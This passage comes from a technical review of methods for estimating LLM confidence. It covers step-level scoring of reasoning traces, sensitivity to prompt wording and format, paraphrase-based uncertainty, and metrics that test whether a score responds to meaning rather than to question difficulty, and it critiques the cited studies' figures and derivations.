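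Even so, PathWeight ranked answers better than self-consistency in every test. The paper highlights a rise in AUROC from 0.609 to 0.815 for Gemma 2 9B on MATH-500, but the lower figure belongs to P(True). Self-consistency is the fairer comparison, because it also uses ten samples:

| Model and question set | Self-consistency | PathWeight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH-500 | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU-Pro | 0.698 | 0.808 |
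| Gemma 2 9B, FOLIO | 0.761 | 0.829 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.731 | 0.820 |
| Llama 8B, FOLIO | 0.800 | 0.855 |

PathWeight reached 0.791 for Llama on MATH-500 with only three traces per question, about the same as self-consistency with ten. Part of its advantage may come from finer scores, which can separate questions that tie in a vote among ten samples. A control that linked steps at random would show how much of the gain depends on finding equivalent steps.

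Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to decide which questions to send to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sending the 15% of questions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.8% to 54.6%. Sending all of them raised it to 58.1%, so the 15% gave more than half of the full gain.

### A confidence score for every step

PathWeight uses shared steps to score an answer. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score each step, so that a user can find the mistake. The method samples 20 traces per question and requires knowing which ones end in a correct answer. A step gets high confidence if it recurs in the correct traces and low confidence if it is missing from them.

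Several of the same researchers wrote the critique arguing that uncertainty methods are just unsupervised clustering. Their own method has an advantage here because it uses labeled answers to identify which traces to trust.

They present the task as an information bottleneck, a general way to compress data while keeping what is relevant to some target. Write $T$ for a trace, $Z$ for the selection of steps that gets high confidence, and $Y$ for correctness. The objective is

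$$\min_Z \; I(T; Z) - \beta\, I(Z; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours a selection that retains little of the trace, and so discards the wording and the incidental steps. The second favours steps that reveal whether the reasoning is correct. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for written traces, so Liu and colleagues replace them with two approximations.

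The step-matching version compares each step with the steps of the correct traces. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of correct traces, the confidence in step $t$ is

$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \operatorname{Agg}\{\text{sim}(t, t') : t' \in S\}.$$

$\operatorname{Agg}$ takes either the best match in each trace or the average over its steps. Similarity is the cosine between embeddings or the entailment model's probability. The formula is step matching motivated by the bottleneck problem. The paper calls it a closed-form solution to that problem, but it contains neither $\beta$ nor any penalty for keeping too many steps.

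Best-match scores ignore the order of the steps, so a program checking trace 1 against trace 2 can match the notebook step wherever it appears. But embeddings can miss a changed operation as easily as a "not", and so can match "3 × 5 = 15" with "3 + 5 = 8", the step that makes trace 3 wrong. Entailment models also make errors, but they are better suited to catching contradictions.

The graph version also uses the dependencies between steps. Liu and colleagues have the model write its solution in a fixed format that lists each step's operation, its result, and the earlier steps it depends on. They build on several earlier graph methods, including reasoning topology, which measures uncertainty in a model's explanations. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning topology as the closest method to theirs, although it constructs its graphs differently.

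In this format, the order in which trace 1 and trace 2 work out the two costs no longer matters, because neither cost depends on the other. To find what two traces have in common, a program looks for their maximum common subgraph, the largest set of matching steps whose connections also match:

1. An entailment model compares every operation in one graph with every operation in the other. Pairs that score at least 0.7 are candidates, and the program keeps the ten best as starting points.
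2. From each starting point, the program adds neighbouring steps if their operations and results also reach 0.7 and don't conflict with the matches so far.
3. It keeps the largest common part it has found, which may not be the largest possible one because it tries only ten starting points.

The target for each step, $m_j$, is the share of correct traces whose common subgraph includes that step. Liu and colleagues check the underlying idea on 1,000 graphs. The average size of the common part relative to the whole is most often near 0.8 for correct traces and near 0.4 for incorrect ones.

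They then train a small neural network on 2,000 graphs to predict $m_j$ from the text of a step and its place in the graph. If $p_j$ is the prediction, the network minimises

$$-\sum_j \big[p_j \ln p_j + (1-p_j)\ln(1-p_j)\big] - \lambda \sum_j \big[m_j \ln p_j + (1-m_j)\ln(1-p_j)\big].$$

The first sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the predictions. Training lowers this entropy, which pushes each $p_j$ towards 0 or 1. The second term rewards agreement with the common subgraphs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

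The entropy term doesn't follow from the derivation in the paper. Liu and colleagues begin with the divergence between the predictions and a prior that keeps few steps, a standard substitute for $I(T;Z)$. That divergence contains the entropy with the opposite sign, so minimising it would raise the entropy instead of lowering it. Their final loss also drops the penalty on keeping many steps. In practice the network is a classifier trained to reproduce the results of the subgraph matching.

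The network works about as well as the matching it approximates. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the network's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for matching common subgraphs directly. On MoreHopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, both scored 0.66. On the harder MATH set, direct matching did better (0.725 against 0.695). The network's main benefit is speed, since it took three minutes on GSM8K and direct matching took 19 hours.

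### How well the step scores work

In these tests, AUROC measures whether correct steps get higher scores than wrong ones. GPT-4o labelled the steps. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, best match | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Cosine, average | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Entailment, best match | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
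| Entailment, average | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Graph version | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, which means the best-match cosine tended to score wrong steps higher than correct ones. When a wrong step is compared with many correct traces, at least one will often contain a sentence with nearly the same wording. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.35.

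For Phi-4-reasoning, replacing cosine similarity with entailment raised AUROC from 0.35 to 0.66, and adding the graph raised it to 0.79. For the other two models, best-match entailment was slightly better than the graph method. On MoreHopQA and MATH, however, the graph method had the highest AUROC for all three models, between 0.58 and 0.81.

Average token probabilities predicted poorly whether a step was correct. On GSM8K, the length-corrected likelihood of a step had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the model. This fits the idea that wrong steps can be as fluent as correct ones.

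The graph version still relied on text. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of the network that processes the operations, AUROC for Phi-4-reasoning on GSM8K fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Removing the part that processes the wider graph lowered it only to 0.72. The subgraphs that supply the network's training targets come from an entailment model, but the network represents each step with text embeddings, so wording could still affect its scores.

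The method also needs to know which steps really depend on which. PRM800K contains mathematics solutions by GPT-4, written in ordinary prose, with human labels for every step. Liu and colleagues turned each solution into a chain in which every sentence leads to the next. On this dataset, the graph version scored 0.66 and average entailment scored 0.82. A chain brings back the dependence on order that the graph was meant to remove, because it makes two independent calculations appear to depend on each other.

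Errors carried over from an earlier mistake can make detection look easier than it is. In trace 3, the addition of 3 and 5 is the only real mistake, but the total of 16 and the change of 34 also differ from every correct trace. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues counted only the first wrong step of each trace. On MoreHopQA, the graph version scored 0.62 for Llama, 0.79 for the DeepSeek model and 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning. Average token entropy also scored 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning.

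People also checked 50 incorrect traces from each of two models. In 80% of the DeepSeek model's traces and 60% of Phi-4-reasoning's, the step they identified as the mistake was the one with the lowest confidence.

### The need for answer labels

Step matching looks for steps that recur in correct traces, so it needs labels showing which traces are correct for every new question. The graph version needs these labels only to train its network, which can then score new traces without them.

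Without labels, one can use all traces as references or keep only those that agree with the majority answer. The table shows the AUROC of the graph version on MoreHopQA for each choice.

| Reference traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Majority answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Correct answer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

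Selecting traces by majority vote barely lowers AUROC for Phi-4-reasoning, where about 80% of the selected traces overlap with the correct ones. For Llama, the overlap is only about 28%, and AUROC drops by 0.07. When most traces share a mistake, that mistake becomes the standard, and a correct step can look like an error.

Where labels exist, they already show whether an answer is wrong, so the step scores are useful mainly for correcting it. Liu and colleagues told models that an answer on MoreHopQA was incorrect and asked them to try again. Showing them the low-confidence steps raised the share of successful corrections by up to 13.5% over feedback on the answer alone. But the prompt with step scores also included the earlier reasoning and an instruction to give a different answer, which the other prompt lacked. Flagging random steps in the same prompt would show how much the scores contributed.

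### Valid steps that few traces contain

Any method that scores steps by how often they recur can give a correct but unusual step a low score, as if it were an error. If trace 2 is the only reference, the total of 23 in trace 1 has no match and scores low, although it is correct. A solution that takes an entirely different approach could get low scores at almost every step.

Liu and colleagues' formula averages over the correct traces, so a step that appears in one of ten and has no partial match in the others gets a confidence of only 0.1. This doesn't support their claim that a creative but valid step can score highly as long as it appears in at least one correct trace. The target for the graph version is also an average.

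To measure the risk, they took the 20% of steps with the lowest confidence and checked how many were correct. The share was between 14.8% and 21.6% across the three models and three question sets, which they consider relatively low. Most flagged steps were therefore wrong, but this doesn't show how often steps from unusual valid methods are flagged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps are flagged and 30 of these (15%) are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps come from an unusual valid method, all 20 could be among those 30. To find out, researchers would have to label the method used in each correct solution and compare how often steps from rare and common methods are flagged.

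More samples help only if some of them use the rare method. On MoreHopQA with Phi-4-reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.60 with five traces to 0.66 with 20, and then hardly changed. A contradiction check like the one in RACE does not penalize an unmatched step unless another trace conflicts with it, so it also misses mistakes that no other trace contradicts.

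## Prompt wording and formatting

The methods for comparing traces all start from a single prompt. But two people rarely ask a question in the same words, and an engineer may change a prompt's layout without meaning to change the task. A new wording or layout can change the answer, the model's confidence in the same answer, or only the form of the answer. These effects need different remedies, as the bike-trip problem shows.

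| Effect of the new prompt | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | "25 miles" becomes "40 miles" | Ask in several wordings and lower the confidence if the answers disagree |
| Only the confidence changes | "25 miles" stays, but its score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | Average the score over several prompts, or use another score |
| Only the layout changes | "25 miles" becomes a data record containing 25 | Convert the answers to a common form before comparing them |

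### Different notation for the same answer

Differences in notation can change both the answer a vote selects and its confidence score. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin. Three samples give 1/2, two give 0.5, one gives "one half" and four give 1/4. A vote over strings picks 1/4, which is wrong, with a confidence of 0.4. If a program first converts the answers to numbers, the vote picks 1/2 with a confidence of 0.6.

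The repair is to extract the final answer from the output and then normalise it, which means converting it to a standard form. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) extracts the first letter from A to E for multiple-choice questions and the last number for numerical ones. Both rules can fail when applied literally. The first such letter in "A careful reading suggests C" is A. The last number in "The answer is 1/2" is 2 unless the program recognises fractions, and "one half" contains no digits. Normalisation can also merge answers that differ, for example if a program drops percent signs and treats 0.5% as 0.5.

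Lists cause similar trouble for scores based on word overlap. "The Baltic states are Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania" has a Rouge-L similarity of 0.55 with a bare list of the same three countries, but 0.88 with a sentence that replaces Lithuania with Poland. A program can extract the items and compare them as sets, but this ignores their order, which matters in a ranking or a set of instructions.

Careful normalisation can keep model rankings similar across prompt templates. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ranked seven models on competition mathematics under 12 templates. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.959 when algebra software checked whether expressions were equivalent, and 0.965 when a language model judged the answers. But such software still makes mistakes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics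 of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared automatic grades with human judgement on 200 outputs, about 50 of which contained mathematical expressions. The program made five errors, all of them rejections of correct mathematical answers because of their formatting.

Confidence measured by voting also depends on how unreadable outputs are counted. If six of ten outputs give B and a program can't extract an answer from the other four, the confidence in B is 1.0 if those four are dropped and 0.6 if they are counted as disagreement. The higher figure is right if the four also contain B in an unexpected layout, and the lower one if they contain other answers. A model judge could read these four before the vote.

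### Sensitivity to prompt format

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a shift of 30 points from changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt. Stronger models may be less sensitive to formatting. In an earlier comparison of four prompt formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), sensitivity fell with capability but did not disappear, and no format was best throughout.

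Some of these gaps may come from how answers are read from the output rather than from the model itself. Mehta gave four models the same questions, drawn from seven sets, under five different output instructions. The table shows how much accuracy and the share of readable answers varied between instructions, averaged over the sets.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable share |
|---|---|---|
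| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

One instruction asked for JSON, a standard format for data records, without any markdown. Phi-4 still began 85.3% of these outputs with a markdown code marker. The program could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. This failure to follow the instruction is weak evidence about whether Phi-4 knew the answers. Another instruction required reasoning before the answer, but Mehta limited outputs to 24 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for it.

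Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid evaluation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they took the option Gemma-2 gave the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote its answer and a language model graded it, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. They report a range of 0.17 for this method, but 12 values with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 0.02. Part of this drop in standard deviation may come from letting the model write its answer, since the probability method doesn't use written answers.

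Overall accuracy can stay stable across prompt templates while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Human graders checked answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, generated with one model per set and greedy decoding. On 27% of the questions, some templates led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. Even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where overall accuracy hardly changed, this happened on 14% of questions. Stable accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

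Training is one possible remedy. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tests whether models become more consistent when trained on the same question in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended form.

### Asking for confidence in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence survives a change in how one asks for it. They fixed their criteria in advance and gave 3,000 questions on facts and mathematics to each of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three formats:

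- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

The study required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer.

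These figures partly reflect how little the numerical responses varied, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. The correlation is also limited because a model can only answer or pass. If it passes on a quarter of questions, the rank correlation between its choices and a score with no ties can be at most 0.75.

The models' stated confidence was also inconsistent with their decisions to answer or pass, and these limits can't explain why. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is $p - 2(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds 2/3. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer. But when models stated a confidence of 90 or higher, they passed on the same question 26.8% of the time.

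The test covers only small models from one family, and its formats differ in more than layout, since choosing whether to answer is a different task from naming a number. Still, a cut-off set for one format may not select similar questions in another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On 842 questions where the researchers could compare the scores, agreement among ten samples had a Brier score of 0.147, and the labels had 0.171.

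### Reworded clinical questions

A reworded prompt is a fair test only if it keeps the original meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked this unusually carefully in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions, half from MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each. Some versions replaced clinical terms with everyday ones, expanded abbreviations or changed the order of a sentence. The answer options stayed the same.

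Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed a two-way entailment test with at least two of three classifiers. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these 1,776, and the clinician rechecked those the language models had rejected. The final set had 1,761 versions.

The researchers tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including nine with medical training. They took the most probable option as the answer and its share of the five options' total probability as the confidence. Nothing in this procedure is random, so any change comes from the new wording. On average across the models and both question sets, a rewording changed the answer about 12% of the time. On about 28% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. Medical training didn't consistently make models more stable.

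Confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.09 on average, depending on the model and question set. This average includes rewordings that changed the answer as well as those that changed only the confidence. It can also miss a change of answer, because if the probabilities of two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the answer changes but the confidence stays at 0.51. Measuring changes in confidence alone would require averaging only over versions with the same answer.

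Some of the instability came from compressing the models to 4-bit precision. On DiagnosisQA, the correctness of LLaMA 3.1 8B's answers changed on 20% of questions with compression and 12% at full precision.

The changes seem to concentrate on certain questions. If each of nine rewordings had an independent 12% chance of changing the answer, about 68% of questions would have at least one change. The observed rate was 28%, which includes only changes in correctness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. If these are the questions on which the model is least sure, disagreement between wordings could be a sign of doubt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were more stable across prompts when their confidence was higher.

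### Using rewording to measure doubt

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, propose a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Have the model rewrite the question ten times under one rule. The four rules are to replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, rewrite the question more freely, or expand it with more context.
2. Answer each version with greedy decoding.
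3. Choose the final answer and its confidence by a vote, as in self-consistency.

The experiments covered three models and three sets of multiple-choice science questions. The headline gains are relative to a baseline that gives every answer a confidence of 100%, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Sampling several answers to the original question is a fairer baseline. The table shows both comparisons for ARC-Challenge, using the expansion rule. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all the options.

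| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original, sampled | 0.746 | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B | Expanded | 0.602 | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original, sampled | 0.436 | 0.602 | 0.761 |
| Llama-2-7B | Expanded | 0.373 | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-13B | Original, sampled | 0.462 | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| Llama-2-13B | Expanded | 0.441 | 0.784 | 0.715 |

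Expansion raised AUROC for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, and the drop in accuracy can itself raise AUROC. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and is equally confident about all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Bad rewriting then garbles 15 of the questions the model would have got right. Its answers to each of those questions now vary, and the most frequent one is wrong. The model now makes 40 errors, 15 of them with low confidence, and its AUROC rises to 0.69 solely because of the errors that the rewriting caused.

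Rewording has no clear advantage on the Brier score, which also reflects the loss of accuracy. Even with the best of the four rules chosen for each combination of model and question set, rewording beats sampling in only four of the nine combinations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewordings may have destroyed the meaning of the question.

Semantic reformulation entropy avoids part of this problem because it scores a separate answer, as earlier tests of semantic entropy did. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three paraphrases of each question, samples eight answers to each paraphrase and computes the entropy over the meanings of all 24 answers. It also replaces the usual grouping step with one that combines exact matches, embeddings and entailment, and then adjusts borderline cases.

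They tested two models on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered the SQuAD questions both with and without the passages, which makes six settings in total. The table shows the average AUROC over these six.

| Questions | Usual grouping | New grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Three paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from the new grouping. With the usual grouping, paraphrasing helped in three settings and hurt in the other three. With the new grouping, it raised AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B on the two question sets without passages and made little difference in the other settings. Drawing 24 samples for the original wording would show how much of this gain comes from having more samples.

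In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) vary the prompt by using eight orders of the worked examples, five ways of presenting the question (the original and four that involve rewriting it), and up to eleven languages. For each problem, the method returns the most frequent answer. Consistency is the share of answers that match it, averaged over the problems.

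On GSM8K, voting across phrasings raised accuracy from 79.7% to 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.6% to 95.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B. On a set of 250 problems, combining phrasing, order and language beat using any one alone for 7 of 12 models, though phrasing alone was slightly better for the largest general models. Answers can differ between languages because a model is weak in one of them, rather than because it is uncertain about the problem. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 91.6% of the problems in English but only 16.4% in Swahili.

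Lai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with consistency at 0.93 when phrasing varied and 0.87 when example order varied, and they suggest using consistency to assess a model's uncertainty when correct answers aren't available. But they computed these correlations across 12 models, not across questions, so the results don't show whether low consistency identifies the questions a model gets wrong. Some correlation also follows from how the two measures are defined. The most frequent answer is at least as common as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy over the same outputs.

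### Variation within and between wordings

If a method samples several answers to several wordings, it mixes two sources of disagreement. The model may vary its answer when the wording stays the same, or it may give different answers to different wordings. Let $p_w$ be the probability of answering 25 to wording $w$ of the bike-trip problem, and let $\bar p$ be its average over the wordings. The variance of an indicator that is 1 for the answer 25 and 0 otherwise is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Adding and subtracting the average of $p_w^2$ splits it into

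$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_w(1-p_w)]}_{\text{within a wording}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_w)}_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

The table applies this to two models, each with three wordings.

| Model | Probability of answering 25 | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure in every wording | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dependent on the wording | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

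The pooled answers give the same confidence, 0.5, for both models. But someone who samples the second model with only one wording could see a confidence of 1.0, either for 25 or for another answer. More samples with that wording wouldn't reveal the problem. For the first model, ordinary sampling would show everything that rewording does.

Entropy also splits into the average entropy within a wording and the mutual information between wording and answer. Semantic reformulation entropy measures only the total. Yang and colleagues' main experiments use greedy decoding, so answers don't vary within a wording and the score measures only variation between wordings.

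Yang and colleagues also analyse the combination of rewording and sampling, modelling both as noise in the model's final internal state. If the two kinds of noise have scales $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $p$ is the answer's probability without noise, its share among the outputs is approximately

$$0.5 + \frac{p - 0.5}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and both scales equal to 1, the share is 0.78. The formula explains why adding rewording to sampling can make an overconfident model less confident, but it doesn't separate the two sources in actual outputs.

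Doing so requires several samples for each wording and a correction for chance. With eight samples per wording, the first model's observed shares would vary even though the true probabilities are all 0.5. This chance variance would average $0.25/8 \approx 0.03$, and one has to subtract it from the observed variance before attributing the rest to wording.

### Paraphrases that change the question

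Variation in a model's answers across different wordings indicates doubt only if the wordings pose the same question. If a paraphrase of the bike-trip problem puts Henry's second stop "15 miles further on" instead of 15 miles before the end, the correct answer becomes 15, and a model that answers both versions correctly will look unsure.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows a subtler change. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. The expanded version adds that the changes happen "through enzyme secretion", which could steer a model towards the stomach option. The model that rewrote the question couldn't check for this overlap because the researchers hid the options from it.

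Paraphrases can also leave out information. When Lai and colleagues gave models only the rewritten question, accuracy fell for all 12 models, including a drop of 5.7 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. A manual check suggested that some rewritten questions had lost details. Accuracy mostly recovered when the original question was added to the prompt. But the prompts then have more text in common, which may reduce the variation the method is supposed to measure.

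Filters can catch some of these changes in meaning. Tong and colleagues keep paraphrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.95 with the original, but a paraphrase that negates the original can fall within that range. Two-way entailment is stricter, and only 15 of the 1,776 clinical versions that passed it failed the later review. That review didn't cover the 224 versions that failed the entailment test, some of which may have kept their meaning. If a filter removes faithful but unusual wordings, models will look more stable than they are.

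The pattern of answers can help researchers decide which paraphrases to check by hand. If one wording gives 15 in all eight samples and the others always give 25, that wording is the first to check. It may have changed the question, or it may have exposed a weakness in the model.

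## Testing whether a score ignores form and responds to meaning

A confidence score should change when an answer's meaning changes, but not when only its form does. Calibration and AUROC don't test for either property, which is why Xia and colleagues' simulated score could reach an AUROC of 0.83 using only the difficulty of the question.

A short calculation gives the same figure. Xia and colleagues drew each question's chance of a correct answer, $r$, uniformly between 0 and 1, and used $r$ as the score for all ten answers to that question. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, so their scores have density $2r$. Wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, so their scores have density $2(1-r)$, and a share $2r - r^2$ of them lie below $r$. The chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one is therefore

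$$\int_0^1 2r\,(2r - r^2)\,dr = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUROC values for factual questions and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. An AUROC in that range looks good but doesn't show that a score uses the answer.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The simulated score does well because AUROC pools all questions, so nearly every comparison is between answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. On the second, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but it is 0.5 within each question, so the score can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

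Their remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each question. If $i^+$ is a random correct answer to a question and $i^-$ a random wrong one, with scores $S_{i^+}$ and $S_{i^-}$, the within-question AUROC is

$$\Pr(S_{i^+} > S_{i^-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{i^+} = S_{i^-}),$$

averaged over all questions that have both kinds of answer.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used a similar measure but pooled the pairs from all questions, so questions with many correct and many wrong answers count for more. They tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions, with 30 sampled answers per question. They also used each confidence method to set the weights in CISC, the voting method their paper introduced. The last column of the table shows how many samples a weighted vote over ten answers saved compared with an unweighted vote of equal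 accuracy.

| Confidence method | Calibration error | Correct answer scores higher, same question | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Of the four methods, the best calibrated saved the least. Ranking the methods by the within-question measure gave the same order as ranking them by savings, but with only four methods this would happen by chance one time in 24.

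Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on how concentrated the next-token distribution is, using five models and questions from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For all five models, each score was better at identifying which questions the model usually got right than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the within-question AUROC was close to chance for all four scores.

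*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that features of the question alone predicted correctness across questions about as well as the model's internal states did, but that the internal states still carried a signal that helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty but leaves the effects of form. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, formatting marks, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words, in all five models and with all four scores. An answer with more symbols can therefore get a higher average than a plainly worded answer with the same meaning. If wrong answers to a question tend to contain fewer symbols, the within-question AUROC will rise for a reason unrelated to meaning.

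### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues designed three metrics that measure how a confidence score responds to changes in wording and meaning. None requires correctness labels. Here, $c(y, t)$ denotes the confidence in answer $y$ under prompt $t$.

For **robustness**, the model answers each of $N$ questions under ten instructions, with greedy decoding. Let $I_i$ be the instructions that lead to the same meaning as the default one for question $i$. Then

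$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}\{c(y_i^{(m)}, t_m) : m \in I_i\}.$$

For **stability**, the prompt stays the same and the model samples ten answers. With $L_i$ for the largest meaning class among them,

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}\{c(y, t) : y \in L_i\}.$$

**Sensitivity** compares $L_i$ with the smallest class, $S_i$. If $D(A, B)$ is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from $A$ and one from $B$, then

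$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i)\big|.$$

For the bike-trip problem, a measure that assigns 0.9 to every output with the answer 25 and 0.4 to the one with the answer 40 has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5.

The simulation included four scores, and treated all correct answers to a question as one meaning class and all wrong ones as another.

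| Simulated score | Calibration error | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of a correct answer | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 with that chance, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sensitivity exposes the difficulty score, which calibration and AUROC did not.

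### Results for ten methods

Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 models, most of them open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used four sets of short factual questions, and GPT-4o judged which answers meant the same thing. The table shows results for seven of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models.

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
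|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, length-corrected | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

SAPLMA is a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, and the attention score is computed from the model's attention weights. Robustness and stability were high for almost every method on all four question sets. The highest sensitivity was 0.28, for P(True) on TriviaQA.

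P(IK) is a real counterpart of the simulated difficulty score. It uses only the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same score, and its sensitivity must be zero. It still had an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and it had the best average rank of the ten methods across all of Xia and colleagues' metrics. Average rank is therefore a poor basis for choosing a score to decide between answers to the same question.

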